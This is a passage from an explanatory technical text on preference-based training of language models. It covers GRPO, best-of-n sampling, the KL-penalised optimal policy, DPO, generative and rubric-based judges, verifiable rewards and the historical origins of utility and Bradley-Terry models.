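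Dividing by the standard deviation has larger consequences, because it erases the size of the gaps between scores. In a group of two, the advantages are always 0.71 and −0.71, whether the scores differ by 3 points or by 0.03. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.03 means people would choose the higher-scoring response 50.7% of the time, so GRPO can give a nearly even preference as much weight as a strong one.

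Chang and colleagues met this problem while training Rufus-Air to search the web, with a language-model judge grading its answers. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores gave a single success in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.75, whether it scored a full point or a tenth of a point above the failures. The team compared two runs that differed only in this division. The run without it had higher pass rates on held-out questions at every matched evaluation, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8 percent against 49.7 to 58.7 percent. Lambert notes that without the division, training gives less weight to hard prompts that only one or two samples get right, though the model may learn the most from those prompts.

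The three algorithms also apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token. RLOO adds it up over the response and subtracts the total from the score, and GRPO usually makes it a separate term in the loss. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common since developers turned to verifiable rewards, and that many recipes for reasoning models drop them.

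### Best-of-n sampling: choosing without training

A developer can also use the reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This extra computation is repeated for every request. According to Lambert, the premium tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Rejection sampling does the extra computation during training instead. Developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, select the best with the reward model and fine-tune the policy on them as if they were demonstrations.

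Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy produces A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. Best-of-n returns C if any of the $n$ draws is C, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^n$. This probability is 0.34 for 4 draws, 0.57 for 8 and 0.81 for 16.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not the sizes of the gaps between them, which come partly from the Bradley-Terry formula. If C scored 300 instead of 3, best-of-n would return it exactly as often. This may help explain a result in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Earlier theoretical work evaluated best-of-n by the average true reward of its responses and found it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block instead use win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that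 its responses win, and prove that a properly tuned version is optimal by this measure in both samples and computation, under minimal conditions on the reference policy and the reward model.

Unlike training, best-of-n has a limit on how far it can move from the reference policy. With $n$ draws, no response can become more than $n$ times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is at most $\log n$. Sixteen draws allow at most 2.8 nats. To reach the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in one task, best-of-n would need more than 22,000 draws per prompt.

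A developer can't choose $n$ from the score alone. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports a test with three language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As $n$ grew, the score of the selected response kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

### The policy that training aims for

The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution. For a given prompt, take each response's probability under the reference policy, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the results sum to one:

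$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

To see why no other policy does better, solve this formula for the reward. With the symbols for prompt and response left out, the result is

$$r = \beta \log Z + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Substituting it into the objective makes the reference policy cancel, leaving

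$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so training can improve the objective only by reducing the remaining KL divergence, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise.

*EXACT* (2026) reaches the same answer with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising something under a constraint. Here the constraint is that the probabilities sum to one. This derivation shows that, at the optimum, the score minus the penalty, $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the same for every response, so moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing.

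For the three responses above and $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 = 2.72$ and $e^3 = 20.1$. Multiplying the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 by these gives 0.5, 1.09 and 2.01, which sum to 3.60. Dividing by that sum gives the new probabilities, 0.14, 0.30 and 0.56. The table adds other values of $\beta$, with best-of-n for comparison.

| Policy | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 3) | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
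|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.98 | 0.70 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 2.83 | 1.88 |
| Best of 4 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 1.63 | 0.53 |
| Best of 8 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 2.14 | 1.00 |

As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the reference policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a generalised form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the evidence. A response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore stays at zero, however high its score.

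Adding a constant $c$ to every score does not change the probabilities, because each weight and $Z(x)$ gain the same factor of $e^{c/\beta}$, which cancels. Scores of 10, 11 and 13 would give the same probabilities as 0, 1 and 3. Each prompt has its own $Z(x)$, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and the offsets that comparisons leave undetermined do not affect the probabilities. Group baselines also remove these offsets, because adding 10 to the scores of all four summaries adds 10 to their average.

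Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$, so a good $\beta$ for one reward model may be a poor one for another. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two responses by these preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$.

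A small $\beta$ can turn a modest majority among labelers into near-unanimity in the model. If 60% of people prefer one of the two pieces of advice about leaving a job, and the reference policy gives each equally often, then at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives the preferred advice 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives the preferred advice 98% of the time.

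Developers can't compute the optimal policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Training instead moves the policy towards it, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that PPO and GRPO in practice optimise approximations of the objective. The formula for the optimal policy still helps predict what a reward model and a value of $\beta$ will encourage. Direct preference optimisation rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which lets developers train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

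### A 2026 recipe: Rufus-Air

The last stage of Rufus-Air shows how developers combine these parts. The policy had 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Chang and colleagues say they added RLHF because responses had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because no earlier stage had explicitly checked the final response for harmful or incoherent content.

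The researchers considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. Before training, they removed pairs with empty or otherwise defective responses and scored the rest with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model.

| Dataset | Pairs kept | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Average tokens, chosen | Average tokens, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 | 624 |
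| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 | 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 | 73 |

The team warns against comparing scores between rows because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero point across datasets. It settled on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. Training on the unfiltered prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. The final run used the filtered prompts without the old responses and labels.

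In each round, the policy generated five responses to each of 768 prompts, the reward model scored all 3,840, and GRPO updated the policy twice. The policy ran on eight machines with eight graphics processors each, and the reward model ran on one more machine. The team released the model from iteration 29. If each iteration was one such round, the policy had seen about 22,000 prompts by then, less than a third of the set. The team reports no KL coefficient for this stage, although it used a small one, 0.001, in the search stage. The short run may have helped keep the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty would.

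The team also subtracted a linear length penalty from the score of an over-long response, but only if the raw score was positive. The penalty therefore depends on where zero falls on the scale, which doesn't matter in the standard objective. Adding 5 to every score on a prompt would cancel out when GRPO subtracts its baseline, but with this penalty it could change which long responses lose points. Preference comparisons don't determine the zero point, so the penalty may have been stricter on some prompts than on others for no good reason. Chang and colleagues call the scores unbounded and noisy, and say that a higher score doesn't always mean a better response.

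The team chose on-policy training so that the reward would act on the policy's own responses rather than on a fixed set of preference data. On-policy training can correct the habits a model actually has, which in this case included giving long answers. A dataset of short replies from 2022 contains few examples of long answers. The argument is plausible, but the team reports no run with an offline method, such as direct preference optimisation, to test it.

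The gains on Arena-Hard v2 are measured by win rates against an older version of GPT-4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Because the judge is not the reward model used to train the policy, these win rates are better evidence of improvement than a rising training score, but no people took part in the evaluation.

Even after the improvement, Rufus-Air won 53.0% of its creative-writing comparisons. GLM-4.5-Air, which a different developer trained from the same base model, won 60.3%. Chang and colleagues say they have not tried a reward model tuned for style.

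## Does training on preferences need a separate scalar reward model?

The standard method trains a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then trains a policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers can skip or replace the reward model by training the policy directly on the comparisons, asking a language model for a written verdict, marking responses against a checklist, or running a program that checks the answer. These options differ in cost and in the tasks they can cover, but most still turn somebody's judgement of quality into a number.

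### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, solved for the reward. Let $\ell^*(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference policy. Then

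$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\ell^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

A developer who knew the optimal policy could read the reward off it, except for the term with $Z(x)$, the sum that nobody can compute. The Bradley-Terry model, however, needs only the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it is the same for the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, and it cancels:

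$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) = \beta\,\big[\ell^*(y_c) - \ell^*(y_r)\big].$$

Now let $\ell_\theta(y)$ be the same log-ratio for the policy in training instead of the optimal one. Putting the gap into the usual reward model loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_\theta(y_r)]\big).$$

The data and the loss are the same as in reward model training. The only change is that the score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a probability ratio, so the policy serves as its own reward model. Lambert thinks people often misunderstand this, although the original paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

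In the three-response example, the substitution recovers the scores up to a constant. The scores were 0, 1 and 3, and at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gave the responses probabilities of 0.14, 0.30 and 0.56, compared with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under the reference policy. The logarithms of the three ratios are −1.28, −0.28 and 1.72. Each is the true score minus $\log Z$, which is 1.28, so the gaps of 1 and 2 between the scores are preserved, and comparisons could never have determined the missing constant.

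Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by one minus the predicted probability of the labeler's choice. Before the first step, the policy equals the reference policy, so every ratio is 1 and every pair has a loss of 0.693. Suppose that after some training the policy is 7.4 times as likely as before to write the chosen summary of the beach post and one-twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The logarithms of these ratios are 2 and −3, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the gap in reward is 0.5. The predicted probability of the labeler's choice is then 0.62 and the weight is 0.38.

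DPO takes much less compute than PPO. Developers don't have to train a reward model or value function, or generate text from the policy during training, and they can compute the gradient for a batch exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Lambert reports a short delay before DPO caught on, while researchers worked out that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β used it in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B followed.

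### Do explicit scores and fresh responses still help?

If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, comparisons were unlimited and covered every response, and the networks could represent any function, DPO and standard RLHF would reach the same policy. With limited data, the policies can differ. The DPO loss depends only on how likely the policy makes the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability shrinks by a larger factor. For example, the loss falls if the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The lost probability moves to responses that nobody compared, which is one way DPO can over-optimise. In standard RLHF, the policy would sample some of those responses and the reward model would score them.

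With a separate reward model, training can also use prompts that have no labels, as InstructGPT did with 31,000 of them. Judging may also be easier to learn than writing. To rank two summaries of the beach post, a model has to identify which one mentions the first date, while a policy has to get every token of a summary right. A few thousand comparisons might be enough to learn the simpler task, and reinforcement learning can then use computation instead of more labels to find responses that score well. But the reward model is trained only on the same comparisons, so its scores for new responses are extrapolations and help only where they are correct.

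Developers can, however, train on fresh responses without reinforcement learning, by sampling pairs from a recent policy, having a judge choose between them and running DPO on the result. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about a million on-policy pairs for its preference stage, and Lambert says that stage substantially improved its chat performance.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps to isolate the value of fresh samples, although that was not its purpose. It compared several methods of training language models to say which of two responses is better. For DPO, the starting model wrote eight assessments of each pair of responses before training, and the training data matched a correct assessment with an incorrect one. For GRPO, the model wrote new assessments throughout training. Both methods used the same human labels and made about 940 updates. Average accuracy over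 seven benchmarks was 65.8% with DPO and 65.9% with GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 66.9% and 67.4% for a 12-billion-parameter one. Fresh samples therefore added very little. But the task had only two possible answers, and the DPO data came from the starting model itself, so the result may not hold for essays or for old data from other models.

Lambert thinks methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out" even though the alternatives are simpler, but he says the benefit is hard to quantify. One reason he gives for their success is that reinforcement learning changes a model narrowly. For example, Tülu 3's last training stage used only mathematics prompts and left the model's other abilities intact. However, that stage used verifiable rewards, so it is better evidence for reinforcement learning than for a learned scalar reward model.

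### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and writes which one is better. It can answer with a single letter or write a critique first. In Li and colleagues' version, the model describes the important strengths and weaknesses of both responses, then chooses A or B.

A judge model can write a critique to give the reason for a preference, which a score alone doesn't show. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Align* that scalar models can come to reward length or formatting because they aren't forced to reason about the content. Writing critiques also lets the judge use the reasoning ability that a language model already has. But the judge can still give a bad reason for a good verdict. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation and wants support. The judge rightly prefers the sympathetic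 reply to the clinical one, but gives the bulleted list as its reason.

The usual training method makes this kind of error more likely. Developers have the model write a critique and a verdict, and reward it when the verdict matches the human label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by luck. The paper compares models' critiques with those of human annotators on the same pairs. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. In mathematics, where it is much harder to guess the answer, the same models almost never reached a right answer by invalid reasoning.

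Newer methods therefore reward the critique as well. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba give a bonus when the model's main arguments overlap enough with a human critique of the same pair. Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. They used these to train a helper model that lists one to five points a good critique should make, and another that marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the numbers of points in those categories, the quality of a critique is

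$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique that makes three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong has a quality $q$ of $6/9$, or 0.67. A wrong verdict gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets $1 + 0.5q$, here 1.33, so a wrong verdict never scores higher than a correct one, however well argued it is. After training, the judge works without the helpers.

Lai and colleagues tested whether better reasons make a judge more useful for training. They trained each of two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two ways. One version earned a reward for every correct verdict. The other also had to give reasons that agreed with a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference for each pair, and a large open model checked the agreement. The team then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The table gives three of their eight benchmarks and the average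 of all eight.

| Judge that trained the policy | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | IFBench (instructions) | Arena-Hard v2 (open-ended requests) | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 67.6 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 53.9 |
| 8B, no further training | 64.8 | 35.0 | 46.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 58.3 | 30.3 | 53.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 64.2 | 26.9 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
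| 14B, no further training | 64.1 | 29.6 | 51.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 64.8 | 31.6 | 55.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 67.2 | 31.6 | 60.2 | 61.7 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone made it slightly less useful overall than leaving it untrained, even though it judged held-out pairs at least as accurately. Rewarding the judges' reasons added about two points at both sizes. The gains were largest on open-ended requests, which another language model scored, and the policy trained with the smaller judge got worse at following precise instructions. The reference explanations also gave the judges access to a much stronger model's reasoning, so some of the benefit may come from that rather than from checking reasons.

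### Turning verdicts into rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, and a verdict only says which of two is better. Both Li and colleagues and the Alibaba team solve this with a double-elimination tournament. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the judge compares them in pairs, and a response drops out after two losses. Li and colleagues then convert the final rank $\rho$ among $K$ responses into a reward:

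$$r = 1 - \frac{\rho - 1}{K - 1}.$$

With eight responses, the winner gets a reward of 1, the runner-up 0.86 and the last 0. These rewards depend only on rank, so GRPO's advantages run from 1.43 to −1.43 in every group, however similar the responses are. If the judge's preferences are circular, the tournament still ranks the responses, and the order may depend on which pairs the judge compared.

This also takes a lot of computation. Eight responses need 14 or 15 matches, each with a written critique, where a scalar model would need eight short scoring passes. At the 64 prompts per step that Li and colleagues used, that is about 900 critiques per step. But their judge produced better policies than one trained on verdicts alone. A 4-billion-parameter policy that started at 15.2% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing requests reached 21.4% with their judge and 19.2% with the verdict-only judge. On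 a test of strict instruction following, the policy's score rose from 84.8% to 87.1% with their judge and fell to 83.7% with the verdict-only judge.

For small models, a scalar reward model may still be the better choice. In the Alibaba team's comparison, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 68.7% accuracy over seven benchmarks, while the team's own 7-billion-parameter generative judge averaged 63.4% (the paper reports 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores). At larger sizes, the generative judge scored higher, with 73.0% for a 32-billion-parameter judge and 71.8% for a 70-billion-parameter scalar model. These models had different starting points and training data, so the trend with size is only suggestive.

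### Written principles and checklists

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human labeler and chooses the response that better fits a principle the developers have written. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, used these choices to train an ordinary preference model for harmlessness, so it still had a separate scalar reward model.

Rubrics can replace the scalar model too. Each prompt gets its own list of criteria, which a language model marks one by one. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, compute the score as the share of criteria that the response meets:

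$$s = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_K}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of criteria and $v_k$ is 1 if the response meets the $k$-th one and 0 if not. Each response gets its own score, so no tournament is needed. The size of a score gap now comes from whoever wrote the list instead of from how consistently people choose, because every criterion counts equally and each new one dilutes the rest.

Yang and colleagues give the example of a rubric for a question whose answer is Canberra, with one criterion for correctness and two for style. A response that names the right city but misses both style criteria scores 0.33, while a wrong answer in the right style scores 0.67. A policy trained on that rubric would learn to prefer the wrong answer.

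Experts can write good rubrics, but not for tens of thousands of prompts, so developers often have a language model write them. Yang and colleagues add criteria one at a time and test each. Ideally, they would train one policy with the criterion and another without it, but that takes too much compute to repeat for every candidate. Instead, a language model writes a response that meets the criterion, then changes it as little as possible to break the criterion. It also writes the best response it can that breaks the criterion, then edits that response to meet it. They keep the criterion only if a judge prefers the version that meets it in both pairs.

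The second pair filters out criteria that only look useful. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the criterion is to check the options in at least two steps. Editing a two-step answer to break the criterion removes its explanation, so the judge prefers the original. But another answer could note that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that into two steps doesn't improve it, so the criterion fails.

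To test whether better rubrics produce better policies, the team trained three small models with GRPO on real user prompts. GPT-4.1-mini checked responses against the criteria during training, and GPT-4.1 judged the finished policies. The table compares the starting policies with policies trained on rubrics from three sources: a single request to a language model, ChaseTail (an earlier method that also refines rubrics over several rounds) and Rubrics on Trial.

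| Policy | Source of rubrics | BiGGen-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None (starting policy) | 64.2 | 16.7 | 27.6 |
| | Single request | 64.4 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| | ChaseTail | 65.9 | 19.4 | 31.9 |
| | Rubrics on Trial | 66.6 | 20.6 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (starting policy) | 69.0 | 29.1 | 53.4 |
| | Single request | 70.8 | 31.9 | 55.2 |
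| | ChaseTail | 71.7 | 35.7 | 55.8 |
| | Rubrics on Trial | 71.6 | 38.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 77.1 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
| | Single request | 77.4 | 42.2 | 73.6 |
| | ChaseTail | 78.9 | 43.7 | 73.7 |
| | Rubrics on Trial | 79.1 | 44.0 | 74.8 |

Every kind of rubric improved every policy, and the tested rubrics usually helped most, though their margin over ChaseTail was often about a point. Response length accounts for part of the improvement in at least one case. The 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 19.3 points without length control and by 9.5 points with it. The checker and the final judge also come from the same model family and may share biases. The comparison includes no policy trained with a scalar reward model, so it doesn't show whether rubrics work better than one.

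Each prompt needs its own rubric, which takes up to ten rounds of writing and comparing responses. Scoring each response then takes one judgement per criterion. Yang and colleagues also warn that their judge may misjudge responses it cannot verify, such as complex code, and suggest running the code instead.

### Rewards that a program can check

With a verifiable reward, a program checks the answer and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers don't need labelers or an assumption about how people choose. A reward of 0 also has a fixed meaning, whereas the zero point on a Bradley-Terry scale is arbitrary.

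Some checks are much faster than others. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a training recipe from NVIDIA, that checking a mathematical answer by rule is orders of magnitude faster than running code. A check is also less informative when the answer is easy to guess. The Alibaba team notes that developers of mathematics models often drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. The flawed critiques behind correct verdicts reflect the same problem, but nobody can rewrite that task in this way.

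A pass-or-fail reward gives a model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails, because all the advantages are zero. A learned reward model would still rank the failures. Li and colleagues faced this problem when all eight of a model's assessments reached the wrong verdict. They let the model revise one of them using notes on what its critique had missed, but without the correct verdict. If the revision succeeded, it replaced the failed attempt, so the rewards differed and the model could learn from them.

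Many requests have no correct answer to check against. The Alibaba team lists role-play and social intelligence as examples, and Li and colleagues add creative writing. A program can confirm that a short story about a bear and a seal has 300 words, but not that anyone would enjoy it. Even when a task has a correct answer, people care about more than correctness. Lambert reports that training for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Magistral, included small rewards for using the expected format and for staying in one language while reasoning. Other developers penalise length to discourage overthinking.

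### How developers combine these signals

No single reward suits every task, so developers choose rewards to fit the task. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained their models in five reinforcement learning stages. The first was RLHF with a learned reward model, and the other four covered instruction following, mathematics, competitive coding and software repair, in that order. They found that the RLHF stage made responses less verbose and improved reasoning well beyond what they expected from training on preferences, and that later stages rarely undid earlier gains. After all five stages, the 8-billion-parameter model had gained 17.9 points on ArenaHard and 14.4 on a coding benchmark.

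The Rufus-Air training recipe ends with RLHF, while DeepSeek-R1's final stage combines verifiable rewards with preference reward models. These recipes start from different models and use different data, so their results can't show which order of training stages is best.

Lambert describes another pattern in open models by late 2026. Developers train a separate specialist for each domain with extensive reinforcement learning, then merge their skills into one model. In the merging step, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, that model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist gives to each token. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. This step needs no reward model, though a specialist may have learned from one. Lambert adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about the method,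 and that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

The methods keep different parts of the original approach. DPO keeps the human comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model, and drops only the separate network. Generative reward models learn from the same comparisons, but developers still have to convert the models' verdicts into numbers before a policy can learn from them. With rubrics, preferences enter earlier, when someone decides which criteria matter, and Yang and colleagues choose those criteria by comparing pairs of responses. Verifiable rewards depart furthest from the original approach, since the result of a test suite doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. But when developers add penalties for length or for switching languages, they reintroduce preferences through weights they choose themselves.

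## Where do the ideas of cost, reward and preference come from?

RLHF draws on the ideas of cost, reward and preference, which developed in separate fields. A developer who sets a length penalty by hand is writing down a cost, as control engineers have done since the 1950s. A test suite that returns 1 or 0 gives a reward, an idea that dates back to experiments on hungry animals. A labeler who picks one of two summaries states a preference, which people have tried to quantify since the seventeenth century. Lambert and colleagues trace how the three ideas came together. Their outline is sound, but several of their dates and credits need correcting.

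### Preference: from wagers to utility

*Logic*, a popular 1662 textbook by Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, contains an early rule for deciding under uncertainty, which is to consider how likely an outcome is as well as how good or bad it would be. (Lambert and colleagues credit only Arnauld, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic* entry names Nicole as co-author.) Arnauld and Nicole complain that people who dread thunder or buy lottery tickets ignore the likelihood. In their example, ten players each stake one crown and the winner takes all ten. A player can win nine crowns or lose one, but is nine times as likely to lose, so the game is fair. In modern notation, the average gain is $0.1 \times 9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. If an organiser keeps one of the ten crowns, players lose a tenth of a crown on average. These pages appear to contain the first use of the word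 "probability" for something measurable.

The rule counts money, and the same sum can matter more to one person than to another. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought the poor man could sensibly sell it for 9,000 and a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He proposed to value a gain by its utility to the person who receives it, and assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth $w$ that the person already has:

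$$du = b\,\frac{dw}{w}, \qquad u(w) = b \log \frac{w}{w_0}.$$

Here $w_0$ is the person's starting wealth and $b$ is a constant. A gamble is worth the certain gain whose utility equals the gamble's average utility. For someone who owns 1,000 ducats, the ticket is worth $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 21{,}000} - 1{,}000$, or 3,583 ducats. For someone who owns 100,000, it is worth 9,545.

Bernoulli used the same formula to advise a merchant shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, so the average loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. He calculated that the merchant should still buy it if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles.

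The formula also solves a puzzle that, according to the HET Website, Bernoulli's cousin Nicholas posed in 1713. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the game pays $2^n$ ducats if that happens on toss $n$. Each possible $n$ adds $2^{-n} \times 2^n = 1$ ducat to the average payment, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. For a person who has no other money and values money by its logarithm, the game is worth as much as 4 ducats. Another Swiss mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, had found much the same solution ten years before Bernoulli published his.

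Lambert and colleagues date the first quantitative application of these ideas to 1931, almost two centuries after Bernoulli priced the merchant's insurance. In between, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham extended the idea of utility from money to the whole of life. In a 1789 book, he listed what makes a pleasure count for more, including its intensity, duration and certainty, and the number of people who share it. He offered no practical way to measure these on a common scale.

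The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926, and it was published in 1931, after his death. Ramsey's advance was to work out a person's utilities and beliefs together, using only their choices between gambles. He first looked for an event that the person considers as likely as not, and used bets on it to compare the differences in utility between outcomes. He could then use the resulting utility scale to measure the person's other beliefs. Suppose someone gives three outcomes utilities of 0, 6 and 10, and is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and taking a bet that brings the best one if it rains and the worst one if it doesn't. That person believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain.

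In the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and proved that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the person acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, the utility of any other outcome is the probability of getting the best at which the person would be equally happy to gamble between best and worst or accept that outcome for certain. Lambert describes this theorem as RLHF's justification for using a scalar reward. But labelers choose between two texts rather than between gambles, and the method that turns their choices into scores has a different origin.

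### Scores from inconsistent choices

People who judge which of two weights is heavier sometimes contradict themselves when the weights are close. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone used such contradictions to build a scale. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, varying in a bell curve around a typical strength $m$, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions vary independently with the same standard deviation $s$, then

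$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i - m_j}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The method doesn't need a physical quantity like weight. In the same year Thurstone had students compare criminal offences in pairs and say which was more serious, and from their answers he placed the offences on a single scale.

Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players who have faced different opponents, since the share of games they win is then a poor guide to their strength. He gave each player $i$ a positive strength $p_i$, set the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$, and searched for the strengths that made the actual results most likely. At the best fit, each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. He also saw that the method fails if a player wins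 every game, because no finite strength is high enough. Similarly, the gap between the scores of two responses can grow without limit when a reward model fits every recorded choice.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at Zermelo's formula independently in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley–Terry model. In practice it differs little from Thurstone's model, because after a change of units the probabilities the two give never differ by more than about one percentage point.

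In 1959, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from a single assumption, that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. It follows that the probability of choosing an option from any set is its strength divided by the total strength of the options in the set. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Applying this rule repeatedly to the options that remain gives the Plackett-Luce model for rankings.

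Critics soon found cases where the assumption fails. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half, and the bus company then adds an identical red bus. Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus even, so the commuter would now drive only a third of the time. A real commuter would presumably keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations. The same problem arises there when two of the four are nearly the same, but not when people compare only two responses.

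### Cost: a formula that the designer writes

Engineers start with a machine to control and a formula for what counts as bad performance. Lambert and colleagues give the example of the energy that a physical system uses. A common formula adds two kinds of badness over time:

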